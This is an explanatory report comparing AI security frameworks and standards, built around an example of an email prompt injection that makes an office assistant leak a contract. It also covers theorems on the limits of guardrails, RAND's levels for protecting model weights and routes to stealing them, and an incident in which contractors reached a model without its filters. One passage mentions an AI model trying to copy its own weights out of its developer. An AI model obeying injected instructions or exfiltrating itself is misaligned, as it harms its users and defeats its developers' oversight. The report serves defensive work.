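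A stranger's email could get a company's AI assistant to send a confidential contract outside the company. The company may have bought the assistant from a supplier that rents the underlying model from the firm that made it. In that case, the model's maker can train it to give less weight to instructions in emails. The supplier can restrict the addresses the assistant may write to. The company decides which files the assistant can open and who reads its logs. None of the three can do all of this alone, and published frameworks divide the work in different ways.

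### Makers and users of models

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. The framework's risk map shows where each risk enters an AI system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. Google assigns each control to "model creators", who train models, "model consumers", who build products with them, or both.

The stray contract falls under two risks on the map. One is prompt injection. The controls for it include filtering the model's inputs, checking its outputs, and training and testing the model against attacks. Google assigns this work to both groups. The other risk is "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, whether or not an attacker caused them. The main control is to limit the agent's permissions, and whoever builds the product must do this.

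It helps for both groups to filter because they have different information. The model's maker sees attacks on thousands of customers and can train against the common ones, but it doesn't know that this contract is confidential or that the recipient is a stranger. The supplier and the company can find out both. Each side may rely on the other's filter, so a buyer should ask what the maker's filter catches and what it leaves to the customer.

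The division is less helpful to a company that bought a finished assistant, because the company neither trains the model nor builds the product. The company may still control the most important setting, the list of folders the assistant can search.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security goals that many organisations already use. The framework has six functions, which for the stray contract might work out like this:

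- Govern: management decides how much risk to accept and who is responsible for the assistant.
- Identify: the company records which files and tools the assistant can reach.
- Protect: the company removes permissions that the assistant does not need.
- Detect: software watches for contracts going to unfamiliar addresses.
- Respond: staff stop the assistant, find the email that caused the problem and tell the customer.
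- Recover: staff restore a clean version of the assistant and check that it works before turning it back on.

NIST divides these functions into 106 narrower goals called subcategories. Megas and colleagues give each subcategory three priority levels, one each for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Level 1 is high, level 2 is moderate and level 3 is "foundational". They warn that foundational does not mean low priority, and that an organisation may need a different order of priorities.

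One subcategory, PR.AA-01, covers identities and passwords. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from a public meeting that April, recommends in a sample row that each AI system have its own traceable identity. If the office assistant logs in with an employee's account, the records will show that the employee sent the contract. If the assistant has its own account, investigators can see that it sent the contract, and the company can disable that account without locking out the employee. A separate account would not stop the assistant from sending the first contract.

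The row has priority 1 for securing AI systems and for thwarting attackers, and priority 2 for using AI in defence. Megas and colleagues call setting these priorities "a subjective exercise", based on observation and expert judgement. Commenters on the draft asked NIST to explain its method and why one subcategory can have three different priorities.

At the April meeting, NIST presented four options: keep the three levels and define them better, add a fourth level for work that should come first, replace the levels with a measure of how far AI security differs from ordinary security, or drop the priorities. The third option would change what the ratings mean. In NIST's sample, the advice to give AI systems their own identities drops from the highest priority to "Minimal", presumably because companies already manage identities for other software. The advice would be just as urgent, but a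 manager who read the new rating as a measure of urgency might postpone one of the cheapest useful controls.

The sample ratings may be only placeholders. In the row on thwarting attackers, NIST noted that standard cybersecurity practices apply, yet rated the difference from ordinary security "Substantial".

NIST repeats the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" throughout the draft, wherever it found nothing specific to AI. This is reassuring for a company with an established security programme, and NIST wrote the draft for readers who have one. A small firm without a programme gets little guidance from the phrase and needs to start with the general framework.

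Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing them. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January meeting wanted consistent vocabulary, worked examples and a profile that would stay stable over time. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. A company can use the December draft for ideas, but writing its priority numbers into a contract would be unwise.

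### Overlays on an existing catalogue

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of numbered controls for information systems of every kind. The controls are more specific than a goal such as "the company manages identities", which leaves open what an administrator should do. American federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, and other organisations may choose to. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation.

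NIST has been preparing overlays for AI since 2025. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to follow the executive order on "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

NIST (2026) set out the method's three steps in an annotated outline that January. NIST first matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have if it follows NIST's baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate damage. Finally, it adapts the selected controls to the use in question.

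The outline's worked example is control AC-06, least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. NIST keeps the existing requirement and adds an explanation that "users" should include services, models and the automated pipelines around them. Applying the control to the office assistant would mean listing the assistant's tasks, finding the fewest permissions they require, and removing the rest. If the assistant answers questions about renewals, it may need to read current contracts but not the directors' correspondence.

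Other controls in the catalogue also fit the stray contract. SC-07(10) covers preventing data from leaving the system, AU-02 covers recording events, and SI-15 covers filtering output. NIST has proposed all three for predictive AI, and none was written with language models in mind.

NIST expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and its first examples fit this. It plans to change the explanation of all 11 sample controls in the outline's summary table and an adjustable setting in one, but none of the requirements. This helps companies that already use the catalogue, since their auditors know how to check these controls. But the examples cover only predictive systems, and agents may need larger changes. "Least privilege" is harder to define for an assistant that chooses its own steps than for a program that predicts when a machine will fail.

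The company with the office assistant will have to wait longest for its volume, because NIST planned to publish the one on agents last, after those on predictive AI, generative AI and AI development, in that order. It hoped to release the introductory and predictive AI volumes for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). In October, the document available for download on the project page was still the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

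### Codes, standards and law

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The code distinguishes developers from "system operators", who run an AI system as part of their business, like the company with the office assistant. Developers and operators who follow the code must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must assess the risk of those permissions. Operators must also keep logs that would help them investigate an incident.

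ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a standard is easier to put into a purchase contract than a government code, and a supplier that signs such a contract has to comply.

ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard that offers voluntary guidance on security threats to AI systems. OWASP says its AI Exchange shaped both this standard and the draft security standard for the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The people who write voluntary guides may therefore influence what the law requires in practice.

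Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must build the system to meet these requirements. The company using it has separate duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system works.

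An assistant that answers customers' emails would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to the stray contract. If the company also used it to rank job applicants, the assistant would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. Screening applicants is also one of the two examples in NIST's outline. If a company sold such a tool in both markets, the law would require it to do work in Europe that NIST only recommends in the United States.

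The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

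Older laws apply in the meantime. European data protection law already requires the company to protect any personal data in the contract appropriately, whatever software it uses.

| Framework | Measures against the stray contract | Who carries them out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SAIF | Filters, output checks, testing and limited permissions | Model makers and companies that build products with models | Voluntary |
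| Cyber AI Profile | A traceable identity for the assistant, among other goals | The company that uses the assistant | Voluntary, and still a draft |
| NIST's control overlays | Least privilege, event records and limits on outgoing data | The organisation that runs the system | Voluntary for companies, and still an outline |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Only necessary permissions, with a risk assessment and logs | Developers and system operators | Voluntary unless a contract requires them |
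| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats and how to deal with them | Organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Resistance to outsiders who try to change what the system does | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, but not for an ordinary office assistant |

The frameworks mostly agree on the controls for this risk. A company that limits the assistant's permissions, gives it its own account, keeps logs and tests it with hostile emails will have done much of what any of them recommends. They differ more on who applies the controls and whether anyone can require them.

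### What a crosswalk shows

A company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments may have to answer questionnaires based on several frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one framework to those in another, so the company can reuse its work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO.

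OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find which controls address a risk, look for gaps, and turn OWASP's advice into a compliance programme. For example, a company that has already adopted least privilege because of NIST's catalogue can look up excessive agency in the crosswalk and see which other frameworks that work counts towards.

A match means that someone judged a control relevant to a vulnerability. Several other things have to be true before the control protects anyone:

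| What has to be true | How to check it for the stray contract |
|---|---|
| A framework contains a relevant control | Look it up in the crosswalk |
| The framework applies to the company | Read the law, or the contract with the customer |
| The company has put the control in place | Inspect the assistant's permissions |
| The control works | Send the assistant hostile emails and see whether a test contract gets out |
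| The control still works | Repeat the test after every change to the model, the tools or the permissions |

The crosswalk covers the first row. An auditor may check the third by reviewing documents and settings. The last two require testing, so a company could pass that audit with a filter that stops almost nothing.

Two filters that satisfy the same control can also differ a lot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares six guardrails for AI agents that control robots or simulated bodies, using five jailbreak attacks on two models. It finds a consistent trade-off among stopping attacks, keeping the agent useful and limiting the guardrail's overhead. A company that installed any of the six could truthfully say it has a guardrail.

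Agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers borrow from one another. Megas and colleagues cite OWASP's lists and MITRE's mitigations as references for their draft, and OWASP matches its lists to NIST's frameworks. If the writers of ten frameworks all recommend filtering input, they may be relying on the same two documents rather than on ten separate sets of evidence.

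References also go out of date. The December draft often refers to "LLM03 Supply Chain", but OWASP renumbered its risks in August 2026 and assigned LLM03 to excessive agency. A reader who looks up only the number will find advice on a different risk.

### Scoring the gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure how much three documents leave out: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI and data protection toolkit, and the European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They audited the documents, identified 136 security concerns, and calculated scores for severity, openings for attackers, the share of concerns left unresolved, and root causes.

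Researchers concluded that NIST's framework failed to address 69.23 percent of the risks they had identified in it, and that the British toolkit left 80 percent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. The European list scored highest for exposure to attack, at 0.51. The researchers blamed vague processes and weak guidance on implementation, and called for stronger, enforceable controls.

The criticism of vague guidance is plausible, since an instruction such as "manage security risks appropriately" doesn't tell the owner of the office assistant what to do. The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on what the researchers counted as a concern and how specific a passage had to be to resolve it. The measurement involved no attackers or testers.

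A small change in the scoring rule can greatly change the result. Suppose two people check a framework against OWASP's 51 vulnerabilities. One counts a vulnerability as covered only if it appears by name in the text, and finds 20, or 39 percent. The other also accepts general rules that limit the damage from many attacks, such as least privilege, and finds 35, or 69 percent. Both have read the text correctly, but the first has measured how much of it is specific to AI, and the second how much of it would be useful.

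The figure of 69.23 percent is also more precise than the method can support. The smallest whole numbers that produce it are 9 out of 13. If there were 13 items, judging one of them differently would change the result to about 62 or 77 percent.

The choice of documents also affects the comparison. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for much of security, but Madhavan and colleagues scored it on its own. A company that applied both frameworks would have more protection than the score suggests.

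A more informative study would have several people score each framework independently, publish how often they disagreed, and count general and specific controls separately. Researchers would then build the same assistant according to each framework and attack each version, to measure how well the framework protects a system rather than what its text covers. That would be expensive, and the result would apply to only one kind of system.

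### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

Most controls for ordinary software stay useful for years once a company has installed them properly. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof to support a different approach for AI systems, in which they are continuously monitored and updated rather than treated as "one and done". Vassilev (2025) set out the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* in December 2025, and the final version (Vassilev, 2026) appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

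The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Vassilev first considers an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some prompts. A "checker", which stands for all the guardrails together, accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then runs as follows:

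1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each can print at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is therefore true that "every program that prints x is longer than n bits".
3. Suppose that the checker could verify this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and prints that x.
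4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it has to contain only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down.
5. The program would therefore print x with fewer than n bits, although the checker has just verified that no such program exists. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, then n takes 20 bits to write down and the whole search program takes 10,020 bits. That program would print a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits.

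Real models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev adapts the argument to these models by assuming that there are far fewer guardrails than potentially harmful prompts, and that programs for printing any prompt up to the limit are available. He also points out that nobody could test every prompt a modern model can accept.

This proof does not establish NIST's conclusion that some prompt can always get past a fixed set of guardrails, however well designed. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, while a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt asks for something forbidden. A filter can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would print the request. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already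 blocks.

No prompt can get past a guardrail that refuses everything. Such a guardrail is useless, but it is a single rule, so a theorem about evading guardrails has to require that the system still answers legitimate requests. Vassilev's theorem has no such condition. The step from an unverifiable truth to a successful jailbreak relies instead on his separate argument about language. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and attackers can hide a request in a story, a role-play or a picture made of letters.

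This argument is persuasive, and the record of broken defences supports it. But that record is empirical, so unlike a mathematical proof, it cannot rule out a better defence in future.

### What follows from the limits

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask a similar question and require that legitimate output get through. Their "guard" is a program that inspects a model's output and blocks it or lets it pass. They assume that the model could produce any finite text. A perfect guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a text violates it.

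A program can enforce a list of banned phrases by searching for them, but a policy such as "Never write code that would delete a customer's files when run" is undecidable in general, because no program can predict the behaviour of every other program. Every guard for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Neither better engineering nor added randomness can remove this trade-off.

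They also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no general procedure can determine from a guard's code whether the guard blocks all of them. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular guard does, especially if it is simple.

A guardrail that misclassified exactly one text of each length would make infinitely many mistakes, yet most users would never encounter one. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error and doesn't show that guardrails are ineffective. Rare mistakes are more of a concern with attackers, who look for them on purpose.

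If output has a maximum length, a perfect guard is always possible in principle, because someone could list every forbidden text. In practice, the list would be too long to write, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

Amer and colleagues' most useful result for the office assistant is that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. One such ban is "Do not send an attachment to an address outside the customer database", because ordinary software can check each address against the database. The guarantee does not cover "Do not reveal anything confidential", because the assistant could reveal a price in an innocent-looking sentence. This is a mathematical reason to prefer limits on what an agent can do over filters on what it reads and writes.

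A perfectly enforced rule can still be a bad one. The assistant could still send one customer's contract to another, because both addresses are in the database. It might also be unable to send a document to a new customer's lawyer on the day the deal has to close. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking too much is also risky, since the blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy. They recommend replacing "the system must never do X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, and naming the people who review the mistakes.

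NIST advises red teams to look for new harmful prompts before attackers find them, and developers to keep updating guardrails against newly discovered prompts. It also advises organisations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, which it expects to happen sooner or later.

The same theorem applies to updated guardrails, because they are still a finite set, so the proof does not measure how much an update helps. The case for updating is economic. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. If a thief can sell a stolen contract for $5,000 and has to spend $2,000 to find a working prompt, the attack is profitable. If updates raise the cost to $20,000, the attack loses money, unless the same prompt works on ten companies that use the same assistant, which brings the cost back to $2,000 per victim. NIST warns that attackers soon reuse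 a weakness found in one company's system against others, so how quickly a supplier updates all its customers matters as much as the quality of each update.

The model's maker and the supplier do most of this work, because they can see attacks on many customers and change the product for all of them. The company using the assistant can repeat its test with hostile emails after each update, since an update that fixes one weakness may introduce another. It can also keep the address rule, which does not depend on anyone discovering the attacker's prompt first.

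## Matching protection to the strength of the attacker

If the office assistant sends out a confidential contract, the company can warn the customer and tighten the assistant's permissions. If a thief steals a developer's model weights, the developer has no comparable remedy, because the thief can make more copies and the developer cannot recall them or switch them off. A single successful theft is enough to cause this loss, even if the developer stopped many earlier attempts.

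A stolen model is also cheap to use, because the thief pays to run it but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens.

Weight theft is the security failure that most directly undoes safety work. The developer's filters and bans on abusive customers run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can train away refusals that may have taken years to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone could then distribute the unrestrained model at scale. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal lists weight theft first in its definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026).

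An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows the difference between misusing a model and stealing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

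The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cites reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and collected 38 ways to steal model weights. It included a method if there was evidence that attackers had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords. The other five cover eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, recruiting or coercing employees, and attacks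 specific to AI.

A strong defence against one category does not make up for a weak defence against another. A developer might guard its main data centre perfectly and still have the model stolen because a researcher kept a second, less protected copy.

The experts rated how feasible each route was for attackers of different strengths. Eight routes were probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have had to think about them.

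In model extraction and distillation, someone uses a model's answers to train another model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that AI companies based in China were doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Better protecting the model's weights would not stop it, because the attacker uses the answers that the developer sells.

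### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and defines a security level (SL) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to protecting research methods. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | What the level typically adds |
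|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Standard security products, limited permissions and more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good practice everywhere, with weights only on servers and a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Few people near the weights, software that makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
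| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, and state resources | Critical protections in hardware, isolated storage and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, and access built up over decades | Near-total isolation of the weights, supervision of everyone with access, and eight independent layers |

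The first two levels mostly require applying familiar security measures thoroughly. SL3 is the first level at which the developer has to distrust its own staff, or at least plan for an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer. Researchers can still use the model, but only through software that does not let them copy it.

The step from SL3 to SL4 is bigger than a tenfold increase in budget suggests. A state agency can intercept communications and give its agents legal cover, neither of which a gang can buy. It may also have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Because it can reuse them, each new operation costs much less than building the capability from scratch. RAND therefore stops relying on software alone at SL4.

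One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the hardware allowed only one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and seriously disrupt legitimate use.

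The experts RAND consulted disagreed more as the attackers got stronger. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed but largely untested proposals. RAND accordingly writes that an SL3 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

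### A developer at level 3

Suppose the firm that made the office assistant's model announces that it protects the weights at SL3. Its defenses should withstand a hobbyist, a professional hacker looking for an easy target, a criminal gang with a million dollars, and a disgruntled engineer who wants to take the model to a competitor. They should not be expected to withstand even a routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency that has targeted the firm.

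A developer with a famous model attracts more attackers than one with an obscure model, so it must stop a larger share of them to keep its risk the same. If it has a 95 percent chance of stopping any one serious criminal operation and twenty gangs try independently, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one steals the weights.

Several kinds of evidence could support the announcement:

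| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy | Which attackers the developer intends to stop | Whether staff follow the policy |
| An inspection of settings and access records | How many people and programs can reach the weights | Routes that the inspectors overlooked |
| A simulated attack by a well-funded outside team | Whether a team of SL3 strength can get through | Whether the next team would |
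| A test in which an employee tries to copy the weights | Whether the developer can stop or catch an insider | Insiders with other jobs or more patience |
| No known theft | Very little | Thefts that nobody has noticed |

The definition of the attacker nearly specifies how to test the defenses. A developer could hire ten experienced professionals for several months, give them up to $1 million, and see how far they get. RAND's SL3 measures include a broadly similar attack by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code.

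If the testers succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the announcement, but failure would be weaker evidence for it. Three failed attacks are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent. Bringing that limit below 10 percent would take 29 failed attacks and cost up to $29 million. Testers also report how close they came and which defences stopped them, which is probably more useful than the number of failed attacks.

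RAND describes its lists of measures as estimated minimums, not a complete standard, so a developer could adopt every SL3 measure and still fall short of SL3.

The attacker classes may also become outdated, because RAND defined them in 2024 by headcount and budget. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, a defence designed for SL2 attackers will face attackers with SL3 capabilities. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), and the break-in does not mean that they could have reached the model weights.

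### What developers have committed to

Leading developers set out their security plans in largely voluntary frameworks that they write themselves. Anthropic's framework uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which resemble RAND's levels but are not the same. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, including security measures to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. The attackers in scope, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

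That month Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all "sophisticated insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 covers insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 but fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and pursue ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. It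 argues that if careful developers stopped to build stronger protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard for models with abilities it classes as High. Because that standard does not use RAND's levels, the two companies' commitments are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other developers have made no public security commitments.

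### What outsiders have found

Commitments are weak evidence that the protections work, and there is little other public evidence. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

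Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation. An outsider cannot see who can reach the weights or how the company monitors them, so the ratings could be too high or too low.

On state attackers, however, Anthropic agrees with its critics. Its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, excludes from the scope of its current safeguards sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. The company added that no leading developer meets the necessary standard. Rosen's comment about SL3 is also plausible for Anthropic, because the company excludes some of the insiders SL3 covers. The public evidence on OpenAI is weaker and rests mainly on Rosen and the two unnamed people.

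### Work towards the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". One obstacle was that a model has to be connected to the internet to serve customers, and no products on the market could defend a connected system against a determined state.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of the problem by covering models that a developer trains and uses internally. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more for its own research than as a product.

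In this design, the whole network has no connection to the outside, and systems can use the weights directly only inside "weight enclaves" within it. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data before it enters the network. They also find that commercial AI chips lack some of the protections the design needs. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to building the design.

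The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as a kind of insider threat. Many of the barriers against human thieves would also help here, but the first version has no measures specific to this threat.

### Whether anyone can check

The public cannot confirm a developer's security level, and some of this secrecy is deliberate. At SL4, RAND recommends treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, since publishing them would help attackers. Outsiders would have trouble telling a developer that followed this advice from one that was hiding poor security.

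Confidential inspection could solve part of the problem, because an auditor with full access could publish a security level and a date without explaining how the defences work. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce their security standards, and identified four elements: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Voluntary frameworks for AI supply some of the requirements but much less of the other three. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

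Even an auditor with full access could not run a realistic test at SL5, because no auditor can assemble 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars and the access a state builds up over decades. Confidence has to come from inspecting the design and testing its parts. Intelligence agencies could do some of this work, and RAND expects that reaching SL5 will probably require their help.

### Cost and delay

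Stronger security can slow research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could delay new models. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

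The reply is that few models need the highest security level, and that waiting makes that level more expensive to reach. A developer can change passwords in a day but cannot rebuild a data centre or redesign a chip on short notice. RAND therefore advises companies that expect to need a high level soon to start on the slowest measures while they finish the easier ones. This does not resolve Anthropic's objection that a company acting alone may fall behind, which only common rules would remove.

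Protecting the weights may also achieve less if the methods used to train them leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an outsider could learn a developer's research methods, some as simple as a casual conversation. A competitor with those methods would still need chips and data, but could avoid years of research.

### Models with public weights

RAND's levels do not apply to models with published weights, because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Such models are a growing part of the field. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers have embraced them, which researchers say is narrowing the gap with the United States.

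The levels can still inform the decision to publish. Publishing a model dangerous enough to need SL4 gives every attacker what SL4 is meant to keep from all but the strongest states. A government would be inconsistent if it required SL4 for one model and allowed another developer to publish an equally capable one. SL4 protection loses much of its safety value once a comparable model is public, although the owner still has a commercial reason to prevent theft.

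A company that downloads a public model also needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. RAND's levels do not address this integrity problem because RAND limited its study to theft and copying.

### Secrecy and outside research

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, study the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Under Thiergart and colleagues' design, they would have to do this inside a weight enclave, with code that the developer had tested and approved. Only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the secure area without an escort. An academic who wanted to check a developer's safety findings might wait months for permission, and the developer would decide whether to grant it.

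Better software could reduce this conflict. RAND thinks that well-designed interfaces can let people work with a model without being able to copy it, and a developer could offer outsiders the same interfaces. Researchers can also study public models, but the results may not carry over to more capable private models.

Protecting research methods creates a harder conflict between security and safety. At the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A technique that makes models safer might also reveal how to make them more capable, so a strict security team would want to keep it inside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each developer decide which methods to protect, so a developer could publish its safety techniques and keep the rest secret if it can tell them apart.

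## Reporting vulnerabilities and recording incidents

A developer can restrict access to its weights and research methods, but it has to let customers use its products, and some customers will find weaknesses in them. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses privately. Staff who receive a report have to decide whether it should go to the security team, the people who work on the model's behaviour, or neither.

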